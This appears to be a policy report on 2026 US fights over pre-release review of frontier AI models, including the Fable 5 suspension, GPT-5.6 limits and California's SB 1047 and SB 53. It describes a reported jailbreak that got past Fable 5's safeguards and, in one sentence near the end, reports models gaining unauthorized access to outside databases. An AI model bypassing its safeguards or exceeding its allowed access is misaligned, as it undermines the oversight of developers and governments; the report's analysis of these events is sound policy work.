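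| 2024 survey cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | AI experts | Whether third parties should set risk thresholds | 51 to 78 percent agreed |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or a deregulatory approach | Majorities in both parties chose standards |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89 percent in favor |
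| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Federal power to block a system "found to pose a risk" | 80 percent in favor |

These results show broad support for review but reveal little about which capabilities people think should trigger it. Verasight's question on independent review covers "the most powerful" systems, a phrase that ranks systems rather than specifying a level of ability, and it doesn't mention any drawbacks. Its question on blocking assumes that someone has already found a risk, but the hard part is deciding how large the risk must be and who should identify it. People may also support a review without expecting much from it. In May, two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

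The cybersecurity respondents came closest to naming a trigger. They wanted oversight before AI systems could do things such as find software vulnerabilities on their own, but 92 percent of them thought existing systems could already do that. Taken literally, their answers mean that review was overdue by the summer of 2026.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35 percent chose a limit below 1 percent, 12 percent chose 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. The survey's most quoted finding is that 61 percent of the 56 people who answered both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents, thought the actual risk was at or above their own limit. Some of those 34 put the risk and the limit in the same range, so only about 25 clearly thought the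 risk was too high.

### Whether people mean what they say

AI developers and politicians have incentives that can shape what they say publicly about AI's dangers. A laboratory that calls its model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules may burden its smaller competitors more. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent of adults thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A president who wants investment has a reason to play down the danger. Both sides had stronger incentives in June 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5.

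Suspicion alone doesn't show that a particular statement is insincere, so it helps to look at what people say when they have little to gain. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the statement's signatory list from July 28, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. The anonymous signatories can't have signed to improve their own reputations, but their signatures still add to the total, and signatories give up very little by asking for tools to slow development *if necessary*.

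A resignation is better evidence of belief than a statement alone, because the person gives up a job. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, who works there, agreed. Coxon also accused the leading laboratories of professing deep concern while speeding ahead. That behavior doesn't show whether the laboratories are sincere, because it would make equal sense if they were afraid but thought their rivals would build the same systems anyway.

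Officials may be understating their concern in public, but the evidence is thin. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasted strong support for mandatory regulation in its confidential survey with the lack of broad public calls for it. That support was 93 percent of the 42 cybersecurity respondents, who were choosing among several kinds of standard, and only 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

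Detailed proposals are more informative than expressions of alarm. According to IAPP, OpenAI has backed global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". However, OpenAI's blueprint would not let the federal evaluator stop a release. Anthropic's draft bill in the autumn was narrower than its June framework. Neither fact proves that the companies' fears are false, because a company can believe that the risk is high and still want to limit an agency's power over its own products.

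### Disagreement within each side

Officials disagree about how to weigh speed against safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But their survey respondents with government experience, 47 percent of whom had served in that department, were slightly more likely to favor safety (32 percent) than speed (29 percent), while 38 percent favored a balance.

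The news outlet NOTUS built a database of Congress members' statements and bills on AI and found that Democrats mostly want more guardrails, while Republicans mostly favor a hands-off approach. By December some Republicans had joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press, but members still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Congressional aides may be less keen on a single national rule than some of the bills' sponsors. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a survey in which 57 percent of aides preferred a combination of federal and state regulation.

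Developers also have different stakes in the same review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House gave a selected group of companies a preview of its framework in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Small companies therefore know less about what the reviewers want, and they have fewer products to sell while they wait.

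## The 2026 disputes in Washington over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for the public to use. According to The Indian Express, the company said the model could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", and one of those flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly thirty years. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic set this limit itself, but less than three months later the Trump administration was deciding who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

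Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In March, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Other parts of the government were still expanding their cooperation with developers. On May 5, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Its new director, Chris Fall, expected the wider cooperation to help it do more "at a critical moment". The new agreements cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements were voluntary, so CAISI could examine models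 from five developers but couldn't require any of them to wait for its results before release.

### From 90 days to 30

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, while some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare.

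Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried about competition with China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays Politico's report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might someday become mandatory. Another reason, Politico reported, was that several chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies. SiliconANGLE (2026) named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a supporter.

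The White House revived the order within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who worked with the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director. Companies had objected that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry, but executives at several of the largest also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days, and signed the order on June 2. Anthropic publicly welcomed it.

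The revision gained the companies 60 days. Otherwise, the leaked draft and the signed text in the Federal Register differ only in minor wording in the section on reviewing models, such as which Commerce official the agencies must consult. The draft already included the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, so the revision did nothing about Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become mandatory.

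Some people may also have misunderstood how long the draft would delay releases. SiliconANGLE described a version in which companies would be asked to provide models "at least" 90 days before release, but the leaked text has "up to 90 days". Unless the White House showed companies a different version, a company that relied on that description would have expected a much longer delay than the draft required.

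### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about a sensitive topic such as hacking or biology, an older model answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

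According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. So Fable 5 had a form of pre-deployment review, but not the one in the executive order, which agencies had until August 1 to design. Several unnamed sources told FOX Business that officials had still made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the order's first test case.

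At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

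The letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials later said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that gave it the abilities of Mythos. Gold identified the partner as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the hours before the letter arrived. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its behavior had damaged trust. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings, and an official claimed the company had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied all of this. The source said there was no retreat, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes,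 and the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

These people all spoke anonymously, and all had reasons to defend their own side. Part of the conflict could still be an honest misunderstanding. If an executive asked for evidence before withdrawing a product, an official who thought the danger urgent might well have taken the request as a refusal.

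Anthropic and the government then negotiated for 18 days. On June 26, officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases.

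In exchange for the lifting of export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and fix them, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity it found, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in an area relevant to national security. It will also share the model's safeguards and lend staff to help with the testing. This amounts to a new capability trigger, broader than the executive order's, which covers only cyber abilities and doesn't mention safeguards. But it depends on how far a model goes beyond existing ones, so a model as dangerous as a rival's current product might not meet it. Anthropic would presumably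 be the first to judge whether a model did.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in its September 1 update, offering Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

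### What Anthropic and the officials disagreed about

Their factual disagreement was about how much the bypass unlocked. According to the account FOX Business reported, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's June 12 statement described a few minor flaws that were already known. By June 30, Anthropic had disclosed that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration.

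This comparison is good evidence about the abilities Amazon's report demonstrated, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked, because testers who get past a safeguard may stop after an easy task. Trying the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't would test this directly. Anthropic said the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it described results only for the flaws in the report. The government hasn't published any results of its own.

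Anthropic and the officials also had no agreed standard for when a safeguard has failed. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently block every jailbreak, so it tries to make narrow ones harmless and universal ones very hard to develop. As a safety margin, it set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, and it considers a bypass minor if it only gets requests of this kind through. The new classifier doesn't block everything either. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

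According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, one part of the department considered the safeguards strong after another part had found them inadequate. Thousands of hours of testing before launch couldn't prevent this dispute, because nobody had agreed in advance which result would justify keeping the model off the market.

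Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Because "existing tools" includes weaker AI models, the first score measures marginal risk, meaning the risk the jailbreak adds to what those tools already allow. An official who cares about total risk would rate the same jailbreak as more serious than Anthropic does, even if the two agreed on every test.

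Anthropic and the government also weighed the potential harms differently. Anthropic thought a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. That follows if every model has at least one narrow jailbreak. Officials were concerned about attacks on critical systems, and a harm that large could justify acting on weak evidence for a few days. Acting on it for 18 days is harder to justify, unless the government learned something during that time that it hasn't disclosed.

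The timing made the dispute more disruptive. An 18-day delay before June 9 would have kept Fable 5 from the public for as long as the suspension did, but customers wouldn't yet have built anything on it. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors were watching. The fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

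Commerce acted under export-control powers rather than the executive order, and the order's disclaimer about licensing doesn't limit those powers. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", which is how an export rule led to the shutdown of a domestic service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

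Anthropic complied, and it didn't object to the government having the power to block releases. It wanted Congress to create that power through a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts", and said this directive didn't meet that standard. The settlement left the question of authority open. Twenty-eight days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any new requirement for government approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

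### GPT-5.6 and a request before launch

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including in chief executive Sam Altman's meetings at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but didn't expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 companies.

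Altman told employees on June 24 that the government had asked for a limited preview. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Two White House offices made the request: the one that handles science and technology policy, and the one that the National Cyber Director leads. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick then phoned Altman, The Decoder reported, although OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. The White House and the Commerce Department may not have been working from the same plan.

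OpenAI's public account on June 26, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder than Altman's memo. It refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean OpenAI only sent officials a list. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI was under no legal order, so it could have refused. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor to shut down two models.

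OpenAI had been thinking about a staged release, so it would probably have shown some caution even if Fable 5 had stayed available. The customer-by-customer approval surprised the company, so that is the part of the rollout most likely to have come from the dispute with Anthropic.

OpenAI and the government didn't publicly disagree about what GPT-5.6 could do, and officials published no assessment of their own. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was below its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol had found bugs and some components of an attack in two web browsers, but it hadn't built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also said that no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

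The limits also applied to the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, at half the price. A trigger based on marginal risk would probably have exempted Terra. But OpenAI also reported that all three versions had improved on a test of cyber skills. Officials may have included Terra and Luna for that reason, or they may have treated the whole release as one product.

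OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from customers and from people defending computer systems, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. But it accepted the limits as the "strongest path" to a wider release within weeks, while the administration worked out a repeatable procedure. Officials said they supported a wider release if further testing raised no concerns. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a person who said the company was unhappy but thought the approvals were temporary. Losing a few weeks of sales would have hurt OpenAI less than a suspension like Anthropic's.

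### An unpublished framework, and Astra

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, and it met with companies the next day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't.

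The document is unclassified and three competitors have already read it, which weakens the case for keeping it secret. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, Stan reported. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made the same request in a letter, and one of its staff argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

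A chemistry test released in October suggests how much the government could disclose. CAISSI, as CAISI was by then called, helped Scale AI develop 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale announced the subjects the test covers and the scores of roughly 30 models, the best of which answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale withheld test data so that developers couldn't train models on it. The NSA has more to protect in a cyber benchmark, but it could still describe its test in this much detail.

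OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for government review, and Altman called the process "productive" in early September. He told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved, CBS News reported. His tone was friendlier than OpenAI's in June, but the two positions are compatible, since OpenAI had objected to officials approving individual customers and Altman was talking about testing. He may also have had a better experience, or less to gain from complaining.

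By December, the deadlines the administration had announced with developers concerned internal controls. CNA reported that the six companies in the White House accord would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. None of the deadlines was for government testing before a release.

### What each side expected and did

The table sets what people said they expected beside what they did. Some of the expectations come from unnamed sources.

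| Episode | What officials expected | What developers expected | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 20 to June 2 | Trump feared losing ground to China; aides thought he would eventually sign | Some thought 90 days too long; several large firms thought an order inevitable | Trump postponed the order, then signed a revised one | Maximum access fell from 90 days to 30 |
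| Fable 5 suspension, June 9 to 12 | Anthropic would treat the launch as the order's first test and fix problems promptly | Some narrow jailbreaks, which safeguards and monitoring would contain | Commerce barred foreign nationals; Anthropic shut off both models | Nobody outside the government's later exceptions could use them |
| Fable 5's return, June 12 to July 1 | Controls might last if Anthropic kept brushing off concerns, a former official said | Anthropic thought it was a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon | Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments; Commerce lifted the controls | Anthropic promised earlier government access to some future models |
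| GPT-5.6, June 24 to 26 | A wider release, if testing raised no concerns | A staged launch, then a wider release within weeks | Officials asked for limits; OpenAI complied and objected | Government approval of each early customer |
| Framework, August | A voluntary program that wouldn't stifle innovation | OpenAI wanted a repeatable process | Officials finished it but didn't publish it | Some companies knew the rules and the public didn't |
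| Astra, by early September | The White House didn't comment to CBS News | Altman thought such reviews would matter more in future | OpenAI submitted the model | OpenAI spoke more warmly of review |

A prediction recorded before the outcome is better evidence for testing a theory than one that surfaced afterward. Sacks's warning is the clearest early example. Twenty-three days after he reportedly gave it, the government forced a company to withdraw a model, but it used export law, and the voluntary framework didn't exist yet. He was right that the government might resort to compulsion, though so far it hasn't done so in the way he expected. OpenAI's forecast of a wider release within weeks was also public in advance.

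Two other entries may be true but deserve less weight as evidence of what people believed beforehand, because they rest on later accounts of those beliefs. The claim that officials had warned Anthropic about a test case appeared in the press only after the suspension, when it helped to justify what the officials had done. OpenAI's surprise at the limits became public on the day the company was explaining them to disappointed customers.

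### What the missing documents could settle

Without the government's full correspondence with Anthropic, at least three explanations of the Fable 5 suspension remain plausible. Officials may have believed that anyone could get Mythos-level help with hacking from a public product. They may have cared less about the bypass than about what they saw as a careless response to it, as the senior official told FOX Business. Or they may have wanted to show other companies that a voluntary order would be enforced. One policy expert told FOX that a tough response was predictable when a company known for talking about safety seemed slow to act on it.

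The terms of the settlement don't show which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic both fixed the reported fault and promised to cooperate more. Internal records from before 5:21 p.m. on June 12 might help. If officials had already checked whether weaker models could do the same things, and acted anyway, the bypass probably wasn't their main reason. If nobody had checked, they may simply have accepted Amazon's finding. The March dispute with the Pentagon could also have influenced them, but the public record contains no direct evidence of this.

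Even less is known about Astra. The public can't tell whether the NSA designated it as a covered frontier model, how long testers had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. To get 30 days of access before the September 3 launch, testers would have needed the model by August 4, the day of the White House meeting about the framework. OpenAI announced three days after that meeting that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. The government may therefore have had Astra before the announcement, or its testers may have had less than 30 days.

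Neither the government nor the developers have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. Outsiders therefore can't compare Astra's treatment with that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released two days earlier.

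## The negotiations over California's bills and the European code of practice

Most accounts of the Washington disputes rest on leaks and unnamed officials. California's legislature, by contrast, publishes each version of a bill, and several companies' letters about SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate frontier models, are also public. Readers can check whether the changes a company asked for appeared in the next version. The European Union's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for large models, is a useful comparison only for the clause on outside evaluation.

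### What SB 1047 first asked of developers

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The first version, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

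Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after outside experts retrained it to bring the capability out. The hazards included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

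This was a "cannot rule out" trigger, like the one OpenAI applied to Astra two years later, but the developer had to apply it for the first time before there was a model to test. As a shortcut, the bill let a developer make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already found safe. Companies could rarely have used this shortcut, because they build frontier models to beat earlier ones.

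Developers judged their own models, whether or not they could make the determination. Those that made it certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Those that couldn't had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and test it after training.

The version of the bill summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* still included the benchmark test. The test had been removed by June 18, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill now covered a newly trained model only if training it took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing power. The Assembly committee stressed the cost threshold when it answered complaints that the bill would burden startups.

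As computing got cheaper, the bill's $100 million cost floor would have exempted larger and larger models. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill covers its model. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost floor.

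### The letters and the August amendments

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, which would let the state sue a company over the contents of its safety protocol. Anthropic thought officials might well be wrong about which measures work. It described such policies as "wet clay", noting that it had spent months on its own and that the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities.

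Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would write and publish their own protocols, and if a catastrophe followed, a poor protocol would count against them in court. This would use what developers know about their own models, but it would work less well for disasters that cost more than the developer is worth.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that legislators amended the bill in mid-August and that Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares five of Anthropic's requests with the bill that passed (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and with SB 53, which California enacted a year later.

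| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency and a new board took over some of its powers | The attorney general enforces the law, and the emergency office receives incident reports |
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly; protocols had to meet a standard of "reasonable care" | Companies publish their own frameworks |
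| Make the quality of a protocol count in court after a catastrophe | Yes | Wiener dropped liability |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | No | Yes |

Anthropic also wanted the state to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill as passed let the agency raise or lower it. The one-way rule reappeared in Congress's FRONTIER Act in 2026.

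On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic said it wasn't certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred. In both this letter and the one it had sent four weeks earlier, Anthropic warned that dangerous abilities were probably coming soon, and in the second it said serious misuse was perhaps one to three years away. Anthropic changed its position because the bill's terms had changed, while its view of the danger stayed much the same.

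On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving the attorney general and a state board authority over weapons risks. But no amendment that left California in charge could have met its main objection.

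Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law. According to LAist, he told reporters he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but he considered Congress paralyzed. He and OpenAI therefore disagreed largely about whether Congress would act, and Anthropic shared his doubt that it would do so in time. More than two years later, Congress is still debating its frontier bills, and OpenAI has asked California to add rules to SB 53.

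Other opponents objected to the bill as a whole. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems with its "underlying construct".

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. The vote was 49 to 15 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, but 41 to 9 according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The Senate had passed the earlier version 32 to 1, and it passed the final bill 29 to 9 the next day, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition grew even though several provisions had become milder, so the campaign against the bill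 is a more likely explanation than the bill's text.

### A veto about size

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on the system's actual risks (Newsom, 2024). He argued that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

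He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill would miss dangerous models and burden harmless uses.

The first objection in the veto message was sound, and changes to the bill had strengthened it. The original benchmark test might have caught some efficient models below the compute threshold, and the $100 million floor, which helped reassure startups, excluded more of them. But a small model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else would probably not have matched frontier models on general benchmarks, so the original test would probably have missed it too.

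Newsom rejected waiting for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone, but he wanted rules that drew on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In 2025, however, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the risk that waiting for stronger evidence could leave the state unprepared if capabilities jumped suddenly.

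### The same compute line, with lighter duties

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier AI. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage the risks but have to disclose how, and outsiders would have ways to check. Senator Scott Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which his office presented as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic endorsed the bill because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

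Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept SB 1047's compute threshold and tied its heavier duties to revenue. Compute and revenue both measure size, so the law misses small, dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have. According to CSIS, an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if he decided that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped that clause, which was the closest SB 53 came to answering Newsom's objection about small models.

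Newsom's objection to regulating models by size can't be the whole reason he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The duties changed much more than the threshold did. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

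When Wiener announced his 2025 amendments, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On liability, SB 53 requires less of developers than Anthropic had offered to accept in July 2024.

Newsom may still have been sincere in objecting to SB 1047's threshold. A crude threshold burdens harmless models less if it only requires developers to publish a report, so someone worried about that burden could reject it in SB 1047 and accept it in SB 53. But this reasoning doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

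### The outside check that came and went

Of all the clauses in the California bills, the one on outside auditors came closest to pre-deployment review. The February 2024 version of SB 1047 mentioned third-party audits only "as appropriate". The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee denied that this amounted to state licensing. That is true in the sense that a private auditor would have issued the certificate, but a developer still couldn't have released the model without it.

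Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* summarizes a later version of the bill that replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028. That version kept the Frontier Model Division, so legislators had already loosened the link between the audit and a model's release before the August amendments abolished the division. Anthropic didn't ask for this change in its July letter. The bill that passed moved the first audits up to 2026, but a developer could release a model without waiting for one and had up to 30 days after the release to send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

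SB 53 did not originally require outside audits. In June 2025, a report by Newsom's expert group proposed third-party evaluation of models. Legislators added an audit requirement in July and removed it before the final vote in September. On outside evaluation, the law requires only that developers disclose whether they used it.

The timing suggests that the experts' argument helped get the audit clause into the bill, and CSIS attributes its removal to industry opposition. In late August, Wiener was negotiating with tech opponents ahead of a committee vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). He may have traded the audit for something else, but CSIS doesn't identify any concession from companies or mention any new evidence that outside audits don't work.

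The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes another California bill, which would require AI auditors to register with the state, but only for audits that state law requires. Without an audit requirement, SB 53 would have given those auditors no work, so the registration bill lost some of its purpose.

New York, like California, removed third-party evaluation from its bill, the RAISE Act, after fierce opposition. But Illinois kept it in SB 315, which the state had approved by June 2026. By then Anthropic was proposing independent evaluators in federal law, and the industry may have been less united against them.

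### California's law in practice

California is still deciding how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists some basic choices that remain open: which companies such rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The report also urges California to ensure that companies tell the government enough about serious incidents, and to strengthen outside evaluation of models.

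Coverage is uncertain partly because outsiders have to estimate how much compute a developer used. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about 15 more between the European threshold and California's. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 even though none of the three models was its own. It may have done so as a precaution, or its own compute count may differ from the public estimate.

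SB 53's supporters hoped that disclosure would produce evidence for later laws. Events have already produced some. Ziosi and the other contributors point out that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. At least for cyber risks, this falls within the one to three years that Anthropic estimated in August 2024.

### Outside evaluation in the European code

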